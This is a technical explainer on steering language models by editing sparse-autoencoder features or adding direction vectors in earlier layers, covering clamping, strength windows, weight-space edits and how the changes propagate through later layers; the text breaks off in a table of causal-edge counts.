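# Steering a model by editing features in an earlier layer: how the change reaches later layers and how well it can be predicted

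## Layers, the residual stream and features

Steering changes what a trained neural network does by changing numbers inside it while it runs. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Someone picks a layer and a property that the layer's internal state seems to track, raises or lowers that property's value, and lets the remaining layers compute on the altered state. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a direction inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 that tracked the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising its value turned the model's text toward the bridge, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

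Editing a feature takes only a few lines of code, but the effect is harder to predict. A large model may have dozens of layers after the edited one, and any of them can pass the change on or cancel it.

### One token's way through the network

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each one. The model then updates each token's vector from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this changing vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

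Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Both read the stream and add their result back to it. If h(l, t) is the vector of token t after layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

u = h(l−1, t) + attention(h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t))

h(l, t) = u + MLP(u)

Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head adds

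Σ_j A(t, j) · W_O W_V h(l−1, j)

to token t. The weight A(t, j) says how much token t takes from token j, while the matrices W_V and W_O fix what it takes and where in the stream the result lands. The head computes A by comparing the tokens' vectors, so an edit to those vectors can change which tokens a head copies from as well as what it copies.

The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream.

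After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the token's final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(logit_i) divided by the sum of exp(logit_j) over all j. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A program then picks the most likely token or samples one from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

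Because every part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Adding a vector δ to the stream after layer l changes the final stream, which the unembedding reads, by δ plus the differences in what layers l+1 and onward write in response to their changed input. The edit doesn't affect layers 1 to l, which have already run in that forward pass.

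An edit also cannot affect earlier tokens, because a causal mask stops attention from drawing on tokens that come later in the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector for "bar" is the same in both, because the words that would settle its meaning come afterwards. In a 26-layer model processing six tokens, an edit at token 4 after layer 12 can change layers 13 to 26 at that token. It can also change the same layers at tokens 5 and 6, because their attention in layer 13 already reads the edited vector, but everything else stays the same.

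Within a single forward pass, an edit affects only later layers. When the model generates text, the edit can also affect earlier layers at later positions. If it leads the model to pick a different next token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and every layer at the new position computes on it, including those below the edit.

### Features as directions

What does someone turn up when they turn up "the Golden Gate Bridge"? The working answer is a direction. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalise this: a representation is linear if each feature i has a direction a_i, and the layer's vector is the sum

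h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m

where z_i says how strongly feature i is present. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to the vector, has to be linear. There is a reason to expect networks to work this way, which is that they consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a direction in a single step.

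Whether a feature has a direction can depend on how one describes the feature. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a model's activations, to recover the board state from a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes that distinguished black stones from white were 62–75% accurate, while probes that distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. Lee and colleagues use this case to show how much the choice of feature matters.

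A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but a language model must represent far more features than it has dimensions. It can do so because the space has a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and because most features are absent from most texts. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, but each one, when active, also registered weakly as some of the others. The researchers call storing more features than dimensions superposition, and the overlap between features interference.

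Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how far this can go. They separate the vector a_i that a feature adds to the layer from the probe vector b_i that reads the feature back out. The reading of feature i is then

b_i · h = Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j)

The term with j = i is the signal, and all the others are interference. If at most k of the m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read all of them accurately, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The corresponding lower bound is nearly as high, so doubling the number of simultaneously active features requires roughly four times the dimensions.

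Steering can increase "cat" without disturbing "happy" only if the vector for cat is perpendicular to the probe for happy, though it need not be perpendicular to the vector for happy. Garg and colleagues show a case where the two features' vectors are clearly not perpendicular, yet linear probes recover both features perfectly. In real models some overlap is normal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists perfectly separate directions among the idealised properties rarely found in practice. Interference also grows in proportion to z_j, so raising a feature to ten times its usual value makes its interference with other readings ten times larger. The proof covers only feature values within a fixed range, and strong edits can push them outside it.

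The claim that networks store features as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and people mean at least two things by it. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, set them apart:

- The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions.
- The strong form holds that all of them are, or the vast majority.

Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong one speculative. The wording varies between authors, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) states even the weak form as the claim that representations are *mostly* linear. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and counterexamples like this count against the strong form taken literally. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can't be refuted,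 because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some" features it covers. They propose that researchers state the hypothesis for one feature at a time and specify the model, layer and dataset. Steering only needs the hypothesis to hold in this narrower form, but it also needs later layers to use the feature's direction. A probe can show that the information is readable at a layer, but only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on it.

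### Sparse autoencoders, neurons and transcoders

Nobody hands out a list of a model's features. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to find one without labels, by learning to rewrite a layer's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two equations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

- h is the model's vector at the chosen place, with d entries.
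- W_enc, the encoder, is a matrix with D rows, where D is the size of the dictionary and much larger than d. Each row is a detector for one feature.
- b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets that the SAE learns.
- σ is a nonlinear function that removes weak responses. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few.
- z holds the D feature values, nearly all of them zero.
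- W_dec, the decoder, has D columns. Column i is the decoder direction of feature i, and raising z_i by one moves the reconstruction by exactly that column.
- ĥ is the reconstruction of h.

Training typically minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of z and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Laptev and colleagues use dictionaries of about 16,000 features on a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the current open collection, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Its dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million entries, and the SAEs are trained with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token.

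Jørgensen and Hansen, like most people who steer with SAEs, take the decoder's directions as the features, because the decoder has to rebuild the vector from the features, while the encoder only has to detect them. The difference h − ĥ is the error, the part of the model's state that the dictionary does not capture. It is never quite zero, and later layers receive it as part of their input, so a careful edit has to leave it unchanged.

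The entries in an SAE's dictionary may not match the features the model really has, so McDougall and colleagues call the entries "latents". Much of the steering literature calls both "features". Smith imagines a model that stores three colours and three shapes as six directions. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape, and look just as successful. People usually label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, which reveals little about what it does in later layers.

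A neuron is a single entry in the longer list inside an MLP, at the point where the nonlinear function acts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but learns to imitate the MLP's computation, producing the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

Learned features are less distinct from neurons than they seemed a few years ago. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these near-copies made up around half of all feature activity, and often more. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which is a reason for some caution about treating them as the model's own parts.

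### Three things to predict after an edit

A forecast about an edit can concern the values of downstream features, the next-token logits, or the behaviour of the text the model goes on to write, such as whether it refuses a request or stays on topic. Testing a forecast of feature values means running the model with and without the edit, applying an SAE at some later layer, and comparing the two versions of z. Papers easily switch between these three kinds of forecast, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

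A feature in a later layer may change as predicted without affecting the logits, because nothing after it depends on it. In experiments on small models of formal languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most SAE features had no causal effect on the model's computation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which drive the next token. One feature it describes responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model only repeated "school". Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix is not a safe way to predict its effect without running the model. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), in middle layers neither that projection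 nor the texts that activate a feature reliably describe its effect.

Reproducing a layer's outputs more accurately doesn't always mean matching the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction on top. The result reproduced the MLPs' outputs worse than transcoders did but matched the model's next-token predictions better. So transcoders get some details of a layer right that hardly affect the logits, and a forecast of later activations could score well on the same details.

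A change in logits does not always change the text. An edit may raise a token's logit by three, but if that token was five below the highest logit, a program that always picks the most likely token will still write the same word. Many tests pose a question with answers A and B and compare only those two logits, without checking whether either is the highest. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes questions on which the unsteered model Gemma-2-9B-IT would have written neither letter. Its most likely token was "As", probably the start of "As a language model…". Comparing the logits for A and B still produces a number in such a case, even though the model would not have given either answer.

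Strong edits also cause other failures. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that at some strengths, the most likely next token is a hyphen or a full stop rather than a token related to the steered concept, and the text becomes incoherent. Some failures appear only after thousands of tokens, so a measurement at a single token would miss them. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a blinded judge was meant to compare 288 sets of three responses, one steered in each direction and one unsteered. The study excluded twelve sets because a response was still running at 4,096 tokens. All twelve came from the model Llama 3.1, seven of them from the 24 prompts on which the edit pushed against refusal.

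An edit can have its intended effect and still change the text in unintended ways, because each generated token becomes input for all later ones. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) studies edits to grammatical tense and aspect. Among outputs where the grammar changed as intended, the similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered text averaged 0.77 when the model was given a sentence to put into another tense, and 0.56 when it could write any sentence. Sometimes the topic changed completely, which none of the study's four main metrics captured.

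## Ways of changing a feature's value

Nearly every edit to a single feature adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. The methods differ in how they set that multiple and whether it depends on what the model has already computed.

### Four operations on one direction

Let h be the vector at the edited layer and token, z the feature's value there, and d the feature's decoder direction (in the SAE equations above, d was the number of entries in h). The usual operations are:

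- Adding a direction: h becomes h + αd.
- Clamping to a value c: h becomes h + (c − z)d.
- Rescaling by a factor r: h becomes h + (r − 1)zd.
- Ablation: h becomes h − zd, which is the same as clamping at 0 or rescaling by 0.

They can do very different things to the same feature, depending on where it stood before the edit:

| Value before the edit | Adding, α = 7 | Clamping, c = 10 | Rescaling, r = 2 | Ablation |
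|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7d | +10d | no change | no change |
| 3 | +7d | +7d | +3d | −3d |
| 12 | +7d | −2d | +12d | −12d |

Clamping a feature at 10 adds 7d in a context where its value is 3 and subtracts 2d in one where its value is 12. A clamp meant to strengthen the feature therefore weakens it wherever its value was already above 10. Averaging over both contexts combines an increase with a decrease, so a result near zero could hide two real effects. Setting the clamp value c above the feature's highest recorded value avoids the change of sign, though the size of the change still varies.

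Rescaling can't introduce a feature that is absent, because any multiple of zero is zero. It suits cases where the choice of features to amplify should depend on the input. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a rescaling method for vision models. The method multiplies all of an image's active SAE features by a factor γ, decodes the result and subtracts the unscaled reconstruction. The decoder's constant offset cancels, leaving (γ − 1) times the sum of the active features' contributions. The method doesn't require choosing a concept or collecting contrasting examples.

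These formulas determine how far the vector moves, but an SAE applied to the edited vector may not give the feature its intended value. If w is the feature's row in the encoder, clamping changes the encoder's output for that feature, before the nonlinear function, by (c − z)(w · d), and w · d need not equal 1. Interference can also change the encoder's outputs for other features.

### Reconstruction error, tokens and several features at once

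Clamping requires running the SAE's encoder, since the size of the change depends on the feature's current value z. Jørgensen and Hansen compute the reconstruction ĥ and store the error e = h − ĥ. They then set the chosen feature to its new value c, decode, and add e back. Everything except the edited feature cancels, so the result is exactly h + (c − z)d.

Leaving out e gives h + (c − z)d − e instead. The −e term remains even when c equals z, so a change in the text might come from the SAE's error rather than the feature edit. When e is dropped, isolating the effect of the edit requires comparing the edited model with one running on the unedited reconstruction, because a comparison with the ordinary model would also include the effect of dropping e. Adding αd directly to h avoids this problem because it doesn't replace h with a reconstruction.

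Experiments also differ in which tokens they edit. Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, including the start-of-text marker. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds 5d only at tokens the model generates, which leaves the model's representation of the request unchanged. Editing the prompt changes that representation too, so the same α can amount to a larger intervention, particularly when the prompt is long.

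Editing several features in one layer changes h to h + Σ α_i d_i. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, adding both at strength α moves the vector by about 1.9α. A pair of features may then appear to steer better than one only because the edit is nearly twice as large, so a fair comparison has to tune the strength separately for the pair and for the single feature. If layer 15 has already been edited, a clamp in layer 19 adds only the remaining difference between the feature's value and its target, whereas an addition in layer 19 adds its full amount whatever the earlier edit did.

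The evidence on combining features is mixed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining SAE features with similar representations improves steering. But when experimenters tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward the Eiffel Tower, using two features in two layers, or eight in four layers, scored only marginally better than using one. Those features may have been redundant, but the experimenters may also have missed the best setting because they were searching for eight strengths at once with a noisy score.

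### From activation addition to Golden Gate Claude

The simplest of these operations was in use before SAE features. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. Their method takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it back during generation. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Rimsky and colleagues extended this in 2024 by averaging over many prompts, which gives the difference-in-means vector. Both methods require someone to name the property in advance and write examples of it.

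SAE features don't need such examples, and each has a value that can be set. Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that clamping such a value could steer a model, and Templeton and colleagues used the same method for their Golden Gate Bridge edit. In May 2024 Anthropic put the edited model online for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. It answered as if it were the bridge, or brought the bridge into replies about other things. Anthropic said the feature came from a middle layer but didn't specify which one.

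Templeton and colleagues reported clamping features at 5 to 10 times their highest recorded value, far outside the model's normal operating range. Clamping at these multiples has not worked as well in at least one smaller model.

### Setting the strength

A value of α means little without the model and layer. Jørgensen and Hansen test clamping values from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2, while the experiment that edits only generated tokens uses 5. The important quantity is the length of the added vector relative to the vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical length of the residual-stream vector grows roughly in line with the layer number, so an added vector of fixed length is about twice as large, relative to the stream, in layer 10 as in layer 20.

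Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, scale by the feature instead. They set

α = steering factor × the feature's highest recorded value

and try 14 factors for each concept. A judge model grades each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. Of ten instructions per concept, five serve to choose the factor and the other five to test it.

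Choosing a strength from five instructions graded on a three-level scale is noisy. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the curve of scores against strength was still very uneven with 50 prompts at each point. Jørgensen and Hansen generate 20 responses at each strength for every feature and repeat the split between tuning and testing ten times. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report that they selected its factor separately for each concept.

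Another possible rule would limit the damage to the model's next-token predictions. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* finds that cross-entropy, the model's loss on those predictions, rises with α, so one could increase α until the loss on ordinary text has risen by a fixed amount, say 0.1. Two features set this way would raise the loss equally, but one might change the model's text much more than the other.

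All these procedures run the steered model many times. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to use the geometry of the SAE's decoder to forecast the smallest coefficient a feature needs.

### The window between no effect and incoherent text

Steering too weakly does nothing visible, and steering too strongly ruins the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* explains why there should be a useful range in between, using a simplified model in which the unembedding acts directly on the edited vector. Call M(i) the average log probability of token i after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. Adding α times the difference-in-means vector then gives token i the probability

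p_i(α) = p_i(0) · exp(α M(i)) / Σ_j p_j(0) · exp(α M(j))

As the steering strength α increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at the current α. This average rises with α because probability moves to tokens with a high M, and it eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. So most tokens related to the concept become more likely up to some strength and then less likely.

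Suppose "Eiffel", "Paris" and "the" start with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 98.9%, and have M values of 3, 2 and 0. At α = 2.5 their probabilities are about 42%, 35% and 23%, and a sampled text could plausibly use any of them. At α = 5 "Eiffel" has 94% and "the" has almost nothing, so the model can't write a sentence. Unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths than related ones, so at some strengths the text expresses the concept and still has its ordinary variety. The peaks also depend on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may be wrong for the next.

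A full transformer has other layers between the edit and the logits, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Tests on real language models still showed the same rise and fall.

The Eiffel Tower experiment shows how narrow the range of usable strengths can be. The experimenters wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, and chose a feature in layer 15 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The feature's highest recorded value was 4.77. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, beyond perhaps a hint of French food and culture, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

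The experimenters then varied the strength over 50 prompts and graded the answers on AxBench's three criteria. As the strength increased, the model began to mention the tower just as instruction-following and fluency dropped rather abruptly. At still higher strengths, the mentions disappeared and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was around half the typical length of the layer's vectors, or about twice the feature's highest recorded value. Even at that strength, the average grades out of 2 were roughly 0.75 for including the concept, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

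Steering strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, yet the multiples Templeton and colleagues used would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50. Nobody has established why Claude could be steered so much more strongly. The larger model may be more robust, the feature may have been better suited to steering, or the two SAEs may scale feature values differently.

Clamping at the best strength made the model write about the tower more often than adding did, without lowering the other grades. A plausible reason is that once the model has written about the tower, its own text raises the feature's value and addition raises it further, while clamping holds it at one level. But Wu and colleagues found clamping less effective than addition on Gemma models, so the result may not extend beyond this model and concept. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens, both separate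 from the edit, also improved the final system by reducing repetition and making the text more fluent.

AxBench shows the same trade-off more broadly. With every steering method tested, models followed instructions less well as the steering factor increased. Steering in earlier layers made responses include the concept better at first and then worse as the factor grew, while in later layers the improvement mostly continued. A test that counts only mentions of the concept could therefore favour a factor so large that the model no longer answers the question.

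### Strengths that follow the activations, and edits in the weights

Clamping and rescaling already adjust themselves to the model's state through z. More generally, an edit can add g(x)u, where u is a fixed direction and g computes a strength from some current activations x. If g is linear, so that g(x) = s · x for some vector s, the edit can go into the model's weights. Let W be the matrix that turns x into the output of an MLP or attention head. Replacing it with W + usᵀ changes the output to

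(W + usᵀ)x = Wx + (s · x)u

The matrix usᵀ has rank 1, so all its columns are multiples of u. The altered model then applies the steering to every input, with no extra code at run time. Clamping an SAE feature doesn't fit this form exactly, because the encoder that computes z is nonlinear.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn an ordinary steering vector v into weight changes. For each attention head and MLP neuron, it chooses s to point along Wᵀv. The strength s · x is then proportional to v · Wx, which is how much the component already writes along v, so the edit in effect rescales each component's own contribution to the steered property. Components whose average output is only weakly aligned with v stay unchanged. Compared with adding v to the activations, the method improved safety by up to 17.2% and truthfulness by 9.8% at equal performance on other tasks.

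In a much-discussed example from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to improve its mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model's main trouble had been looping. It repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33.1% after it.

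Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Subtracting the average activations on one set from those on the other gave a difference-in-means vector for looping, u, scaled to length 1. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns w_j of its last matrix, and Astra changed selected columns to

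w_j − α(u · w_j)u

At α = 1 the column writes nothing along u, which is an ablation. At α = 6 a column that used to add 1 unit of u subtracts 5. The edit is the rescaling described above with r = 1 − α, applied only to what those columns write along u.

Astra tried several versions in layers 15 and 19 on batches of training problems, where the original model got about 9% right. Changing every column gave 33% at α = 1 and 48% at α = 3. The final version changed only the 64 columns per layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text, at α = 6, and reached 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on the choice of direction. Astra tested each version on a new batch, so small differences between them are uncertain.

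Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength linear in the current activations. They also improved on it by training s, which they call the sensing vector, while keeping u fixed. Barry found s by solving an optimisation problem that required a strong push away from u on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. With Astra's direction, this matched the original edit on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9% in Barry's tests) while changing an eighth as many weights.

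The direction u came from a small amount of synthetic text. Wang and colleagues found Astra's short synthetic examples substantially more effective than the model's real output as a source for u. In Barry's results, the direction from synthetic text also did better on mathematics, where the direction from real output scored 47.8%, but the two did about equally well on a test of instruction-following.

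Takehi and colleagues described the work as one model "natively" editing another's weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra wrote Python programs and could run the small model on up to 50 batches, much as a human engineer would. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited Qwen model already scores 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The Qwen edit removed a behaviour that was blocking an ability the model had, and there is little sign that it added mathematical skill.

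Suppressing the loops may not require a strength that varies with the activations. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradients to choose and train between 140 and 139,750 weights of the same model. The changes concentrated on one nearly constant entry in each of the first three layers. Because those entries hardly vary, an edit confined to them adds nearly the same vector every time. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's full-strength edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but at 32,768 tokens Astra's was ahead, with 52.1% against about 46%. The edits also differ in their layers and in how they were found, so the comparison doesn't show how much a varying strength helps. Astra's edit combined with Syed's at half strength scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's alone.

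## How an edit travels through later layers

The residual stream carries an added vector αd forward unchanged, while each later layer responds to its altered input. If the edit comes after layer l, and r(k) is the difference it makes to what layer k writes, the stream after a later layer m has changed by

Δh(m) = αd + r(l+1) + r(l+2) + … + r(m)

The first term is known without running the model, but the responses are harder to work out because each one depends on all the earlier ones.

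### How a layer responds to a changed input

The simplified layer equations above leave out normalisation. A typical layer rescales the stream's vector h before its attention and again before its MLP. The common version, RMSNorm, turns h into √n · h / ‖h‖, where n is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the vector's length, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The outputs of attention and the MLP therefore depend on the direction of h, not its length.

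Where the stream's vectors grow longer with depth, as in Llama 3.1 8B, an edit therefore loses influence as it passes through the later layers. A strong edit also weakens other features, even those that don't overlap with it, because it lengthens the vector before normalisation. Adding a vector perpendicular to h and half as long, roughly the best strength in the Eiffel Tower experiment, makes the result 1.12 times as long as h. Normalisation then leaves every feature perpendicular to the edit 11% weaker. If the added vector is as long as h, the loss is 29%.

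Normalisation can also make particular edits less effective. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers, and the researchers traced the problem to the normalisation at the input of layer 25.

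In the MLP, the edit shifts the weighted sum that each neuron computes from the normalised vector. A neuron far below its threshold stays off, while one well above it changes its output in proportion to the shift. If the shift carries the sum across the threshold, only the part of the shift above the threshold affects the output. Many current models use a smooth curve instead of a hard threshold, but a very negative sum still produces an output close to zero.

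*RoVE* (2026), a paper on how attention handles position, uses the standard names for attention's two routes: the QK circuit (for query and key) sets where a head looks, and the OV circuit (for output and value) sets what it copies. Let v_j be what a head would copy from token j, and A_j the weight it gives that token. When an edit changes both, the head's output becomes

Σ (A_j + ΔA_j)(v_j + Δv_j) = Σ A_j v_j + Σ A_j Δv_j + Σ ΔA_j v_j + Σ ΔA_j Δv_j

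The second sum on the right is the altered content copied with the old weights, and the third is the old content copied with the new weights. The last sum matters only when both changes are large. The weights come from a softmax, so they can shift abruptly. A head with scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Raising the lower score by 0.1 barely changes the weights, but raising it by 4 swaps them.

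*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that an edit to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once, so no single simple term describes how the edit redirects attention. The paper studies edits to the queries alone, for which such a term exists.

An edit that adds the same vector αd to every token is more limited in how it can change a head's attention pattern. If we ignore normalisation and position encoding, the change in the values adds αW_O W_V d to the head's output at every token, whatever the attention pattern, because each token's attention weights sum to 1. The change in the keys adds the same amount to all of a token's attention scores, so it doesn't affect the softmax. Only the change in the queries can alter the attention pattern.

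That may partly explain the results Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha report in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026). They steered three language models at every token while holding parts of each model's attention at their unsteered values. Freezing the attention weights, which determine how much each head draws from each token, reduced the steering effect by less than a tenth. Freezing the information the heads copied reduced it by well over half. Removing the steering vector from the inputs to the MLPs reduced it by a little under half. They tested only one behaviour, and an edit at a single token could depend much more on the attention weights.

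Sinii and colleagues got a similar result with a vector added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they instead added it after that layer's attention, so that it reached only the MLP and the unembedding, it kept over half of the improvement. Feeding it into the value side of a single head recovered the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the improvement, but no single head accounted for the rest.

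### The first-order forecast

Let φ_j(h) be the value of downstream feature j when the edited layer's state is h and the rest of the input stays the same. Computing φ_j means running all the layers in between and then an SAE encoder. Along the edit's direction, φ_j(h + αd) depends on just one number, α. By the chain rule, its slope at α = 0 is the sum of (∂φ_j/∂h_i)d_i over all entries i, or ∇φ_j(h) · d. Following the tangent line from there gives

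Δu_j = φ_j(h + αd) − φ_j(h) ≈ α ∇φ_j(h) · d

where Δu_j is the change in feature j. If the edit covers several tokens, each contributes a term of this kind. The same formula works for logits, with the logit in place of the feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, sets out both versions as a motivation for forecasting side effects from feature statistics, and treats them as no more than that.

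The gradient already includes every route through the later layers. Let M_k be the Jacobian of what layer k writes. Because the layer adds its output to the stream, the Jacobian of the whole step is I + M_k, where I is the identity matrix. After two layers, a small change d has become

(I + M_2)(I + M_1)d = d + M_1 d + M_2 d + M_2 M_1 d

After two layers, the predicted change from adding a steering vector is the sum of four terms: the vector carried straight through, the first layer's response to it, the second layer's response to it, and the second layer's response to the first layer's response. The number of terms doubles with each layer, so after 20 layers there are about a million. For an active SAE feature with encoder row w_j, the forecast change in activation is α times the dot product of w_j with the sum of these terms, where α is the steering strength.

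A small example shows where the forecast works. Suppose a later feature has the value

c = 2 · max(0, a − 0.5b − 1)

where a is the feature that someone edits and b is another feature, which works against it.

| b | Edit to a | c before | Forecast for c | Actual c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With b = 2, c is active whenever a is above 2, and its slope there is 2. Raising a from 3 to 4 therefore changes c by the amount the slope predicts. When a is ablated, c reaches zero once a falls to 2, and the rest of the ablation has no effect on it. The slope correctly predicts that c falls, but the predicted drop is three times too large.

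With b = 6, the threshold for a rises to 4. The slope at a = 3 is zero, so the forecast is that the later feature won't change, however strong the edit. In fact, raising a to 6 makes the later feature as active as it was in the successful case with b = 2. A cautious trial that raised a only to 4 would still have no effect, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

For a smooth function, the linear forecast's error is at most ½Lα²‖d‖², where α is the edit's strength, d is its direction, and L bounds how fast the slope changes along the edit. Doubling the strength doubles the forecast but quadruples this bound. SAE features aren't always smooth. A JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to its threshold value, which the slope doesn't capture, and a TopK feature can drop to zero because other features have grown. The forecast is most reliable for weak edits that leave attention weights almost unchanged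 and affect features already well above their thresholds. Ablating a strongly active feature, or clamping one at several times its highest recorded value, is usually far outside that range.

### How many later features respond

Some of the most extensive measurements come from models of cell biology such as Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's active genes as its tokens. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained SAEs with 4,608 features on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Kendiukhov chose 30 features with clear biological labels in each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, ablated them one at a time in 200 cells, and recorded every feature in the later layers. Two features counted as a causal edge if ablating the earlier one changed the later one by more than 0.5 standard deviations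 (Cohen's d), consistently across cells.

The 120 source features had 52,116 edges in total. The average number of edges per source feature changed with distance as follows:

| Source layer | Edges in the nearest later layers | Edges in layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200–215 in each of layers 1–5 | 58 |
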